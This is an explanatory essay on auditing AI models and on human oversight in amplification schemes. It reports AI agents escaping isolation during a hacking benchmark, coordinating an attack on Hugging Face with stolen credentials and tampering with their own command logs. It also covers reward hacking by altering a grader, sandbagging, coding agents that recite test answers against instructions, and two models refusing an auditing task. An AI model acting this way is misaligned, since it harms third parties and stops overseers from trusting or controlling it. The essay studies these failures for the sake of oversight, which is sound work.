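| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Having the target model write users' messages exposed its favouritism towards Anthropic. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, because such users had appeared in its training data. The agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 audits of another. None of the tools for examining the model's internals helped.

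Those tools were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, but made little difference on models trained on conversations with the same milder training. On the two groups with the stricter training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. The four groups are equal in size, so the gains and losses almost cancel out. Much of the loss comes from steering towards honesty. The other four tools would average between 38% and 39%, slightly better than chat alone.

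Information about a model's internals can still help an agent decide what to ask about. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects and succeeded in eight. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that generate prompts, so it did not need to look inside the model.

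This doesn't settle whether auditors need access to a model's internals. Every behaviour in the benchmark shows up in the target's output if the agent finds the right prompt, which favours tools that try many prompts. In a different auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, studying outputs was not enough to identify models deliberately underperforming on tests. Internals matter most for problems that an auditor cannot provoke, and Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods for examining internals are good enough to catch failures that behavioural tests miss.

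How a model acquired its behaviour affected agents' success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, the models trained on documents and with the milder suppression of confessions. They succeeded in 22.2% of audits of models trained on conversations and with the stricter suppression. In that second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group, if either, resembles a future model whose problem was not planted.

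### Evidence the agent does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, by applying it to a model and having a separate language model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify that model's hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's audits, which the researchers call a tool-to-agent gap.

Agents sometimes hardly use a good tool. In two thirds of the audits where they could have the target model continue raw text, they never did. With automatically generated prompts, this tool reliably revealed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but agents that had to write their own prompts found those behaviours in only about 15% of audits.

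Having a tool can also lead an agent to neglect methods that work. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, and agents spent their time investigating them. Petri turns short instructions into long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. With its results, agents recognised models that give in to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without them. But agents with Petri's results questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation. They recognised a model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 for agents without the results.

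In other audits, the agent looked at the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents followed up with general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of another model described how its enthusiasm grew during a conversation, and agents reported this as sycophancy.

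An assistant can therefore fail an overseer even when its tools work. In recursive reward modelling, the overseer would see the agent's report but not the raw output of its tools, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had missed a clue or there was none to find. Stronger agents may narrow the gap, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect further work on the tools to help too. They also warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because planting a narrow behaviour changes only a small part of a model. Some agents may also have found real faults in Llama that the benchmark counted as wrong answers.

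In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a critique of developers' assessments of their own models' alignment. It argues that the weaknesses in these assessments are not yet critical, because current models seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever an audit finds. But its author is unsure whether current techniques alone could reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

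### Six days, three people and 1,300 transcripts

Auditors may also have to explain what models have already done. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI finding out what the agents had done and why.

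For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. It did not examine any model's internals. A person could in principle read all of this material, but many transcripts were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work for all of them.

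The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. They estimate that this would have cost roughly $400,000 in API fees, which OpenAI waived. That is about $300 per transcript, although part of the total was for analysing the message board.

Much of the work consisted of 12 sweeps through the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. The model listed relevant entries, explained their context and rated their importance from one to five. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, searched some of the transcripts further and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators chose the questions and inspected selected passages, much as H does in iterated amplification. But the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the sweeps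 the investigators didn't have time to absorb much of it.

METR calls its analysis agents "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A general sweep for deception overlooked agents that had altered the recorded output of their own commands. A sweep specifically for this tampering found at least 96 transcripts but missed at least one case the investigators knew about.

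The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one of the attackers had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The agent that wrote this up did not clearly state that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour.

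Both reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators could not question it. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

Their best check was to sample messages at random and try to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. When they had only about 285 transcripts, a sample of 100 messages included 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and they traced three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15, then about 25% of a larger sample of roughly 300 messages. All of these results showed that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages from the final data, the auditing agents traced 93 to the exact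 action that produced them.

The investigators also checked their estimated times for individual actions by asking OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

These checks worked because each question had a definite answer that someone could look up. Conclusions about the attackers' motives were harder to check, since a short passage often made no sense without much of the surrounding transcript. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but people alone could not have carried out such an investigation in the time available.

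### How many alarms are real

The investigators could not measure how often their agents were wrong because they had no answer key. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. The transcripts came from MALT, a dataset METR built from agents working on METR's own benchmarks. The auditors were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a prompt similar to the one METR had used in an earlier test. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the task. Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for ordinary users.

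An auditor that flags more transcripts catches more misconduct but also raises more false alarms. Hall and Thompson therefore compared auditors at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%, meaning each auditor flagged one in 20 innocent transcripts. At that rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

In one of the easy cases, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a coding contest and instead changed the grading function so that every submission would pass. It explained this in its written reasoning, and every auditor agreed with the human label. The sandbagging cases were more artificial because researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then removed the instruction from the transcript. Detection rates for spontaneous sandbagging could therefore be different.

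A 5% false-positive rate sounds low, but its effect depends on how common misconduct is. If p is the share of transcripts with misconduct, d the share of those that the auditor catches and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to 100,000 transcripts, with the reported 80% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate. The rates of misconduct are illustrative.

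| Transcripts with misconduct | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 4% | 3,200 | 800 | 4,800 | 40% |
| 1% | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

A reviewer can expect most flags to be right when one transcript in five contains misconduct. If only one in 1,000 does, the reviewer has to read more than 60 flagged transcripts to find one real case, and could easily start dismissing flags. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%, without any loss of detection, for half the flags to be real when misconduct occurs in 1% of transcripts.

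Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable when it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate can correct for known error rates. If the auditor flags a share q of all transcripts, then

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

For example, if it flags 8% of transcripts, the estimated rate of misconduct is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. This works even though most of the flags are wrong.

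But the correction depends on knowing the false-positive rate precisely. If the rate on these transcripts were actually 6%, the same calculation would give 2.7%. When true misconduct is 1%, the auditor flags 5.75% of transcripts, so assuming a 6% false-positive rate would give an estimate below zero. Auditors therefore measure common misconduct much better than rare misconduct. An auditor's error rates on benchmark transcripts also may not apply to ordinary work.

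### Checking the auditor

Requiring the agent to cite its evidence makes each flag quicker to review. If an exact passage lets a person settle a case in two minutes instead of 20, the 5,750 flags in the 1% example take about 190 hours instead of 1,900. The saving is smaller when the reviewer needs a lot of context to understand the passage, as the METR investigators often did. Because the agent chooses the passage, a reviewer can use it to confirm that an event occurred but not to rule out an innocent explanation that the agent left out.

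Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports on an analysis by the University of Oxford and SaferAI of how AI companies supervise their own coding agents. When an agent submits code with an account of what it did and why, reviewers tend to accept its stated intentions and so review the code less independently. An auditing agent's report could have the same effect, which is another reason to show reviewers the evidence before the verdict.

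Time for human review is scarce even at large companies. People at Anthropic review roughly 30 summaries a week from the system that monitors its coding agents, according to Help Net Security. At that pace, reviewing 5,750 flags would take more than three and a half years, so software has to discard or combine most flags before anyone sees them.

One way to do this is to have a second auditor check every flag. If it had the same error rates as the first auditor and its mistakes were independent, it would confirm 640 of the 800 real cases in the 1% example and about 250 of the 4,950 false alarms. The share of real flags would rise from 14% to 72%, but missed cases would rise from 200 to 360. Because language models make many of the same errors, a real second auditor would probably remove fewer false alarms.

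Repeating a whole audit can find problems that one attempt missed. An agent with a sparse autoencoder detected the bias against AI regulation in half of its audits. If that is its true success rate, four audits would find the bias at least once about 94% of the time. If the agent finds a problem in only one of 16 audits, four audits would find it about 23% of the time. Running four audits would also give the reviewer up to 40 predictions to check instead of ten.

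Outside investigators who want to rerun an audit also need access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation of an incident requires investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Removing parts of the training data and training again would also help find the cause, but would be much more expensive than reading transcripts.

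Developers can measure an auditor's detection rate by planting cases with known answers among those it examines. If it catches all 50 planted cases, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of similar cases. The limit to similar cases matters, because in AuditBench the same 14 behaviours were more than twice as hard to find in one group of models as in another. Success on one kind of planted case is therefore weak evidence of success on another. Planted cases also take work to produce and take up some of the reviewers' time.

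People can look for unplanned failures by reviewing a random sample of the transcripts that the auditor did not flag. In the 1% example, 200 of the 94,250 unflagged transcripts contain misconduct, so a reviewer would have to read about 1,400 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a reviewer reads only 300 and finds nothing, up to about 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain misconduct. That is more than 900 cases, which is more than the auditor caught.

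Such samples would matter even more if the auditor were trained on the reviewers' verdicts, as in recursive reward modelling. Reviewers who saw only flagged transcripts could penalise false alarms but not missed cases. The auditor could then earn a high reward by flagging only the most obvious misconduct. None of these studies trained an auditor on human verdicts, so they do not show how large a sample would be needed to prevent this.

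Sampling also requires a collection to sample from. A company can store its agents' transcripts and choose some at random, but nobody can list everything a model might do. Reviewers who tested a model on a random selection of real users' requests would soon notice a habit of flattering people, but they would probably not notice that it praises researchers from one company unless several of those researchers were in the sample.

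## Which judgements remain with people

An overseer who cannot repeat an auditing agent's work can still decide what the agent should look for and what to do about its findings. "Human judgement" covers several acts of this kind, and an overseer can hand some of them to an assistant while keeping the others. Suppose she has to decide whether an online shop should release a new chatbot. She has to:

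1. choose the question, such as whether the chatbot deceives customers
2. say what would count as an answer, including whether leaving out a fact counts as deception
3. decompose the question, for example into what the chatbot's activations represented and what it told the customer
4. weigh the findings, which may conflict
5. accept or reject the verdict
6. decide what follows, such as release, retraining or a warning to customers

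### What the 2018 papers hand over

In the founding papers on iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, people take part in most of these acts, but assistants are expected to take over more of the work as they improve.

| Act | Iterated amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The designer chooses the training questions | The user sets the task, and the agent may help decide when to ask for feedback |
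| Saying what counts as an answer | H shows this by how H combines the replies, and X learns it | The user shows this through feedback, and the reward model learns it |
| Decomposing | H at first, later possibly X | The user, possibly with one agent proposing the parts and another looking for omissions |
| Weighing the findings | H, eventually with help from X | The user, who leaves more details to agents as trust grows |
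| Accepting the verdict | H gives the final answer in some training examples, and H' does so in the rest | The user judges some outcomes, and the reward model scores the rest |
| Deciding what follows | Not covered, since X only answers questions | The user can approve a plan before an agent carries it out |

Christiano and colleagues argue that a person has to take part because the training objective exists only in how H coordinates the copies of X. But they also suggest that a very sophisticated X might choose the subquestions and that X could eventually help combine the replies. X would then be doing the coordination that was supposed to supply the objective. If X learned to do this from H's examples, the objective would still come from H, but H might not be there to notice when a new question needed a different approach. In Hubinger's version, the model could replace the person on a fixed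 share of the questions, or more often when it is confident.

Leike and colleagues compare their scheme to a company in which every manager evaluates only their own staff. The user teaches employees to do their jobs, teaches managers to evaluate them and gives instructions to the chief executive. As the company adds levels, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and gives more general feedback, leaving the details to agents once the user is confident that the agents can handle them. Delegation therefore depends on the user's confidence, which can be misplaced. Most of the people who failed to fix the planted defects in a coding agent's work were confident in the result.

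### How much an overseer should have to understand

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which announced the experiments with critiques of summaries, describes a long-term hope that assistants will take on "all of the cognitive labor needed for evaluation", so that people can concentrate on communicating their preferences. In the chatbot example, the overseer would say how honest she wants the chatbot to be, and assistants would find out whether it meets that standard. The experiments were an early step towards this, since people could evaluate a summary without help in only about ten minutes.

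*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, sets a standard for the final judgement but does not divide the work between people and AI. Its approach, called "amplified oversight", aims for a training signal as good as one a person could give if they understood all the reasons for a model's output and could reflect on it without limit. For example, when a person tries to judge a move by the Go program AlphaGo, AI systems help to identify the reasons for the move. The method reduces any question that is too hard to supervise to questions that people can hopefully answer.

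People can be systematically biased even on simple questions. The Google DeepMind plan suggests that researchers could model these biases and correct for them. The correction would replace the overseer's answer with a prediction of what she would have said without the bias. That is reasonable when someone can check the prediction, but on a question of value there may be nothing to check it against. Christiano and colleagues raised a similar objection to methods that infer people's goals from their behaviour. Predicting what people would prefer if they had fewer cognitive limitations requires a model of human thinking, and data cannot show which model is right because nobody observes people's true preferences.

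People can also be useful because they make different mistakes from AI systems. At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues made this complementarity a goal for amplified oversight, and combining human and AI verdicts improved fact-checking. In two wider studies that Rishub Jain led outside the company in 2026, the gain mostly disappeared. Xu and colleagues found that an AI model was right on 68.9% of 952 test questions, and that using human answers for some of them raised this to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, one model was right on 65.3% of questions, slightly more than unaided committees of people. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%. The researchers then tried 260 combinations of datasets and methods for choosing between human and AI answers. On average, even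 the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better source alone.

A person still added something that a second model would not, because human errors were less similar to a model's errors (a correlation of 0.41) than two models' errors were to each other (0.60). Xu and colleagues found that people were good at spotting manipulation that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. It is hard to know when to rely on the person, because on questions about deception the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Letting a model replace the person whenever the model is confident, as Hubinger suggests, could therefore remove the person from cases where the model is wrong.

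In all of these approaches, a person's understanding matters mainly because it leads to better verdicts. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) makes that understanding the goal. In agentic interpretability, a language model proactively helps a person understand it over several turns of conversation. To do this, it builds a mental model of what the person knows and where they are confused, which in turn helps the person build a better mental model of the language model. In a simple case, the language model remembers that the user has never heard of gravitational waves. A more elaborate system could keep an organised map of what the user has and has not understood.

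If an overseer does not know what a probe is, the model could explain it before she sees a probe's results. She would then be better able to ask her own questions and notice when a finding does not fit. But she also has to judge the model that gave her the explanation. If that model were deceptive, or if training had rewarded it for satisfying overseers, it could use its estimate of what she does not know to predict which errors she is likely to miss. She would need evidence from another source to check what she had learned.

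### Approving a verdict without following it

Suppose an assistant reports that the chatbot deceives customers in one rare situation. The overseer cannot follow the argument, which depends on thousands of measurements. She approves the verdict anyway, and it is correct. This would satisfy the Google DeepMind standard, since she would have reached the same verdict with full understanding. It also fits OpenAI's hope, if the assistant applied her preferences. It does little to achieve the aim of agentic interpretability, because she has learned almost nothing about the chatbot.

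Her approval is evidence that the verdict is correct only if she would have been less likely to approve a wrong one. Suppose that 90% of the assistant's verdicts are right, and that she approves 95% of the right verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones. The chance that a verdict she approves is right is then

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) ≈ 91%

so her review has added about one percentage point. If she understood the arguments well enough to approve only 30% of the wrong verdicts, the figure would be about 97%. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a person's signature on a report can mean very little even when the report is correct.

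Giving the overseer several explanations to choose from may not help much. In one part of *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people saw up to three answers from a model, in random order and each with a short argument. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on a dataset about lying and 16% of the time on one about values and emotions. They did not know which answer the model preferred, so they were not simply deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer may have come with the more convincing argument, or the question may have misled people and the model in the same way.

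An overseer can have good reasons to accept a verdict without following its argument. Patients rely on blood tests without knowing the chemistry, because other people have compared the results with known cases. An overseer could likewise rely on an assistant with a good record on chatbots whose faults were known. She would then be judging the procedure instead of the individual verdict. Recursive reward modelling needs this trust at its later levels. But a record can include only cases that someone was able to check, and the assistant may do worse on cases that nobody can check.

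The overseer also needs to understand some of the grounds for a verdict to decide what to do next. Researchers traced Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies to faulty training data by following a lead from an interpreter's explanations. A correct verdict that the model sometimes answers in the wrong language would not have been enough for them to work out what to fix. Similarly, if the chatbot's overseer knew that it deceived customers but not why, she could delay its release, but she would have to guess whether to change its training data, its instructions or the stock records it reads.

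### Explanations for AI readers

An explanation can also be useful to an AI agent without helping a person. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed statistical models for AI readers. These models predict a number from a table of data and are far simpler than a chatbot. Researchers have traditionally judged whether such models are interpretable partly by testing human readers. Singh and colleagues tested a language model instead, measuring how well it could predict a statistical model's behaviour from its description, a property called simulatability.

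A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, designed the models in a loop:

1. The agent writes or changes a program that defines a type of model and prints a description of it.
2. The program learns from 65 datasets, and the system measures how accurately it predicts new data.
3. The program also learns from artificial data. GPT-4o reads only the printed description and answers questions about what the resulting model would do.
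4. The agent records both scores and tries another idea.

For example, a description might be the equation

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

GPT-4o might have to predict y when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0 (the answer is 5.97), or name the input that hardly matters (x₂). It might also have to work backwards to find the x₀ that makes y equal 8.95 when the other inputs are 0 (the answer is 3). Across all the models, GPT-4o passed a basic prediction test 90% of the time, but a test of working backwards only 25%.

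The researchers wrote 200 tests, used 43 in the loop and held back 157 to check the results. Nine runs produced 467 new models. On the held-back tests, GPT-4o answered 17% of questions correctly about the most accurate existing model and 71% about HingeEBM, a new model that predicted almost as well. GPT-4o's scores correlated with those from GPT-5.4 (0.83) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.85). GPT-5.4 was stricter, partly because it declined to answer when a description lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly.

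The new models also helped AI agents analyse data. Singh and colleagues gave ten of them to four agents working on 13 datasets, and GPT-4o scored the agents' reports against analyses by human experts. Average scores rose by 8% to 73%, with the largest gains for the weakest agents. Telling the agents to use existing interpretability software instead made little difference. In a mortgage dataset, HingeEBM's printed coefficients helped agents notice that gender had a small effect, which an overseer investigating discrimination would want to know.

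The descriptions also had two problems. Some of the new models scored well on the 43 tests in the loop but much worse on the others, and the researchers found that these models' descriptions often just stated answers to the tests, although the agent's instructions forbade this. Other descriptions simplified what the model did. For example, HingeEBM can print a straight-line effect for an input but use a bent line to make its predictions. Suppose its prediction stays at 0 until the input reaches 5, then rises by 2 per unit to 10 at an input of 10. The best straight line through this pattern gives 2.5 at an input of 5, where the real prediction is 0. The tests would reveal a large enough discrepancy, but only if they covered that part of the range.

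Singh and colleagues did not test whether people could understand the descriptions, and they say it is unclear how well their score measures this. Many people might understand them, because the coding agents often kept the descriptions short and several of the new models print a compact equation or table. The study is therefore not an example of an explanation that only AI systems can use. But its score would not fall if people could not understand a description, so the same method could produce such an explanation for a more complicated model.

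If an agent could use 500 pages of symbols to predict the chatbot's replies almost perfectly, the overseer could benefit even if she couldn't read the symbols. She could ask the agent what the chatbot would say to a customer in a hurry when a product has sold out, then run the conversation to check. After enough correct predictions, she might reasonably rely on the agent to find situations in which the chatbot misbehaves. But she would have to think of the right questions, and even with accurate predictions she would have to judge for herself whether to call the chatbot deceptive. If another assistant translated the 500 pages for her, she would need to test that translation as well. Agents in a training scheme can pass such explanations to each other, but she can use only the parts she receives in a form she understands.

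### Separating facts from values

OpenAI's hope depends on separating facts, which assistants can establish, from values, which people supply. The founding paper on iterated amplification already makes this separation look difficult. Christiano and colleagues write that combining the answers to subquestions usually involves both facts and value judgements, and their plan for comparing two transit systems mixes the two at a low level. One subquestion about the cost of each design is how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones. They divide it into three more, about interest rates, the returns on other uses of the money, and "our intrinsic time preferences". The last is about how much people care about the future, but the plan lists it like any other question that a copy of X could answer.

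The discount rate can decide which of two designs is cheaper. Suppose one costs 100 million today and the other costs 150 million in 20 years. If people discount future costs by 1% a year, the second costs the equivalent of about 123 million today, so the first is cheaper. At 3%, the second costs the equivalent of about 83 million and is cheaper. An assistant that chose 3% because it is a common figure would have made a value judgement, and an overseer who saw only the total costs would not know it.

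The word "deceptive" mixes facts and values. When Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own answer to a sum without mentioning that a rigged tool had returned a different one, the investigators concluded that it had not planned to deceive. Someone who thinks deception requires an intention to mislead would say this was not deception, but someone who thinks users are entitled to know when a tool's answer differs from the model's could accept every fact in the report and still call the silence deceptive. An assistant that reports only "not deceptive" has chosen between these views.

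The definition of deception also affects which facts an assistant looks for. If deception requires an intention, the assistant should look for a plan in the model's activations. If withholding information is enough, it should work out what the user would have wanted to know and compare that with the reply. An overseer who hands over the decomposition may therefore hand over the definition too. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people working on the gardening subtasks had no opportunity to apply their own idea of deception.

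An assistant could learn people's values, as X is meant to learn H's, and then predict what the overseer would call deceptive. It would often be right, but the overseer can correct a bad prediction only if the report shows where the assistant predicted her judgement. Xu and colleagues also argue that value judgements need human input especially in unfamiliar situations, where an AI system cannot reliably determine what people want.

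### Fixing the criteria in advance

The overseer could try to settle the value questions before the assistants start work. She might decide that the chatbot deceives a customer if it makes a statement that its activations represent as false and that the customer is likely to rely on. Assistants would then only have to establish whether both conditions hold. The advantages are that other people can read the criteria and object to them, the same standard applies to every conversation, and an assistant cannot quietly change what "deceptive" means to suit its evidence.

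Under her criteria, a chatbot that said a product was in stock while internally representing it as sold out would correctly count as deceptive. The model that kept quiet about the faulty tool would not, because it said nothing false. To change this, she could add that withholding information a customer would want also counts as deception. But the chatbot would then count as deceptive whenever it failed to mention that another shop was cheaper. She could limit the rule to information that customers are entitled to, but someone would have to decide what that includes, which is the kind of question the criteria were supposed to settle.

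Leike and colleagues expected that some of what people want could not be stated simply and precisely, which is one reason they proposed learning it from feedback. For example, an overseer could label a few hundred conversations as deceptive or acceptable and train a reward model on the labels. The labels could capture distinctions she finds hard to put into words, but they would cover only the kinds of conversation she had seen, and other people could not inspect them as easily as a written rule.

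Fixed criteria are also easier for a model in training to exploit. The coding agents in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* knew the 43 tests, and some of the models they designed passed by reciting the answers. The 157 held-back tests revealed this. Singh and colleagues suggest running future tests through a separate service so that the agent never sees them. The overseer could also keep some of her criteria private. But if she repeatedly rejected chatbots for failing those criteria, she would start to select for chatbots that satisfied them too, whether or not they were honest.

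She can therefore treat the criteria as a draft and revise them when she finds a conversation they misclassify. To find such conversations, she has to read some that passed as well as those the assistants flagged. She also needs to see what the chatbot represented and what it said, because the word "acceptable" would not reveal a gap in the rule.

Even careful revision would not settle whose criteria the assistants should apply. The shop might accept a chatbot that never mentions a cheaper product, but its customers might object. Leike and colleagues left such disagreements out of their proposal, which concerns one agent and one user. Assistants could estimate how many customers would object and how much money the shop would lose by satisfying them, but the shop, its customers or a regulator would still have to decide whether the objections or the lost money should matter more.
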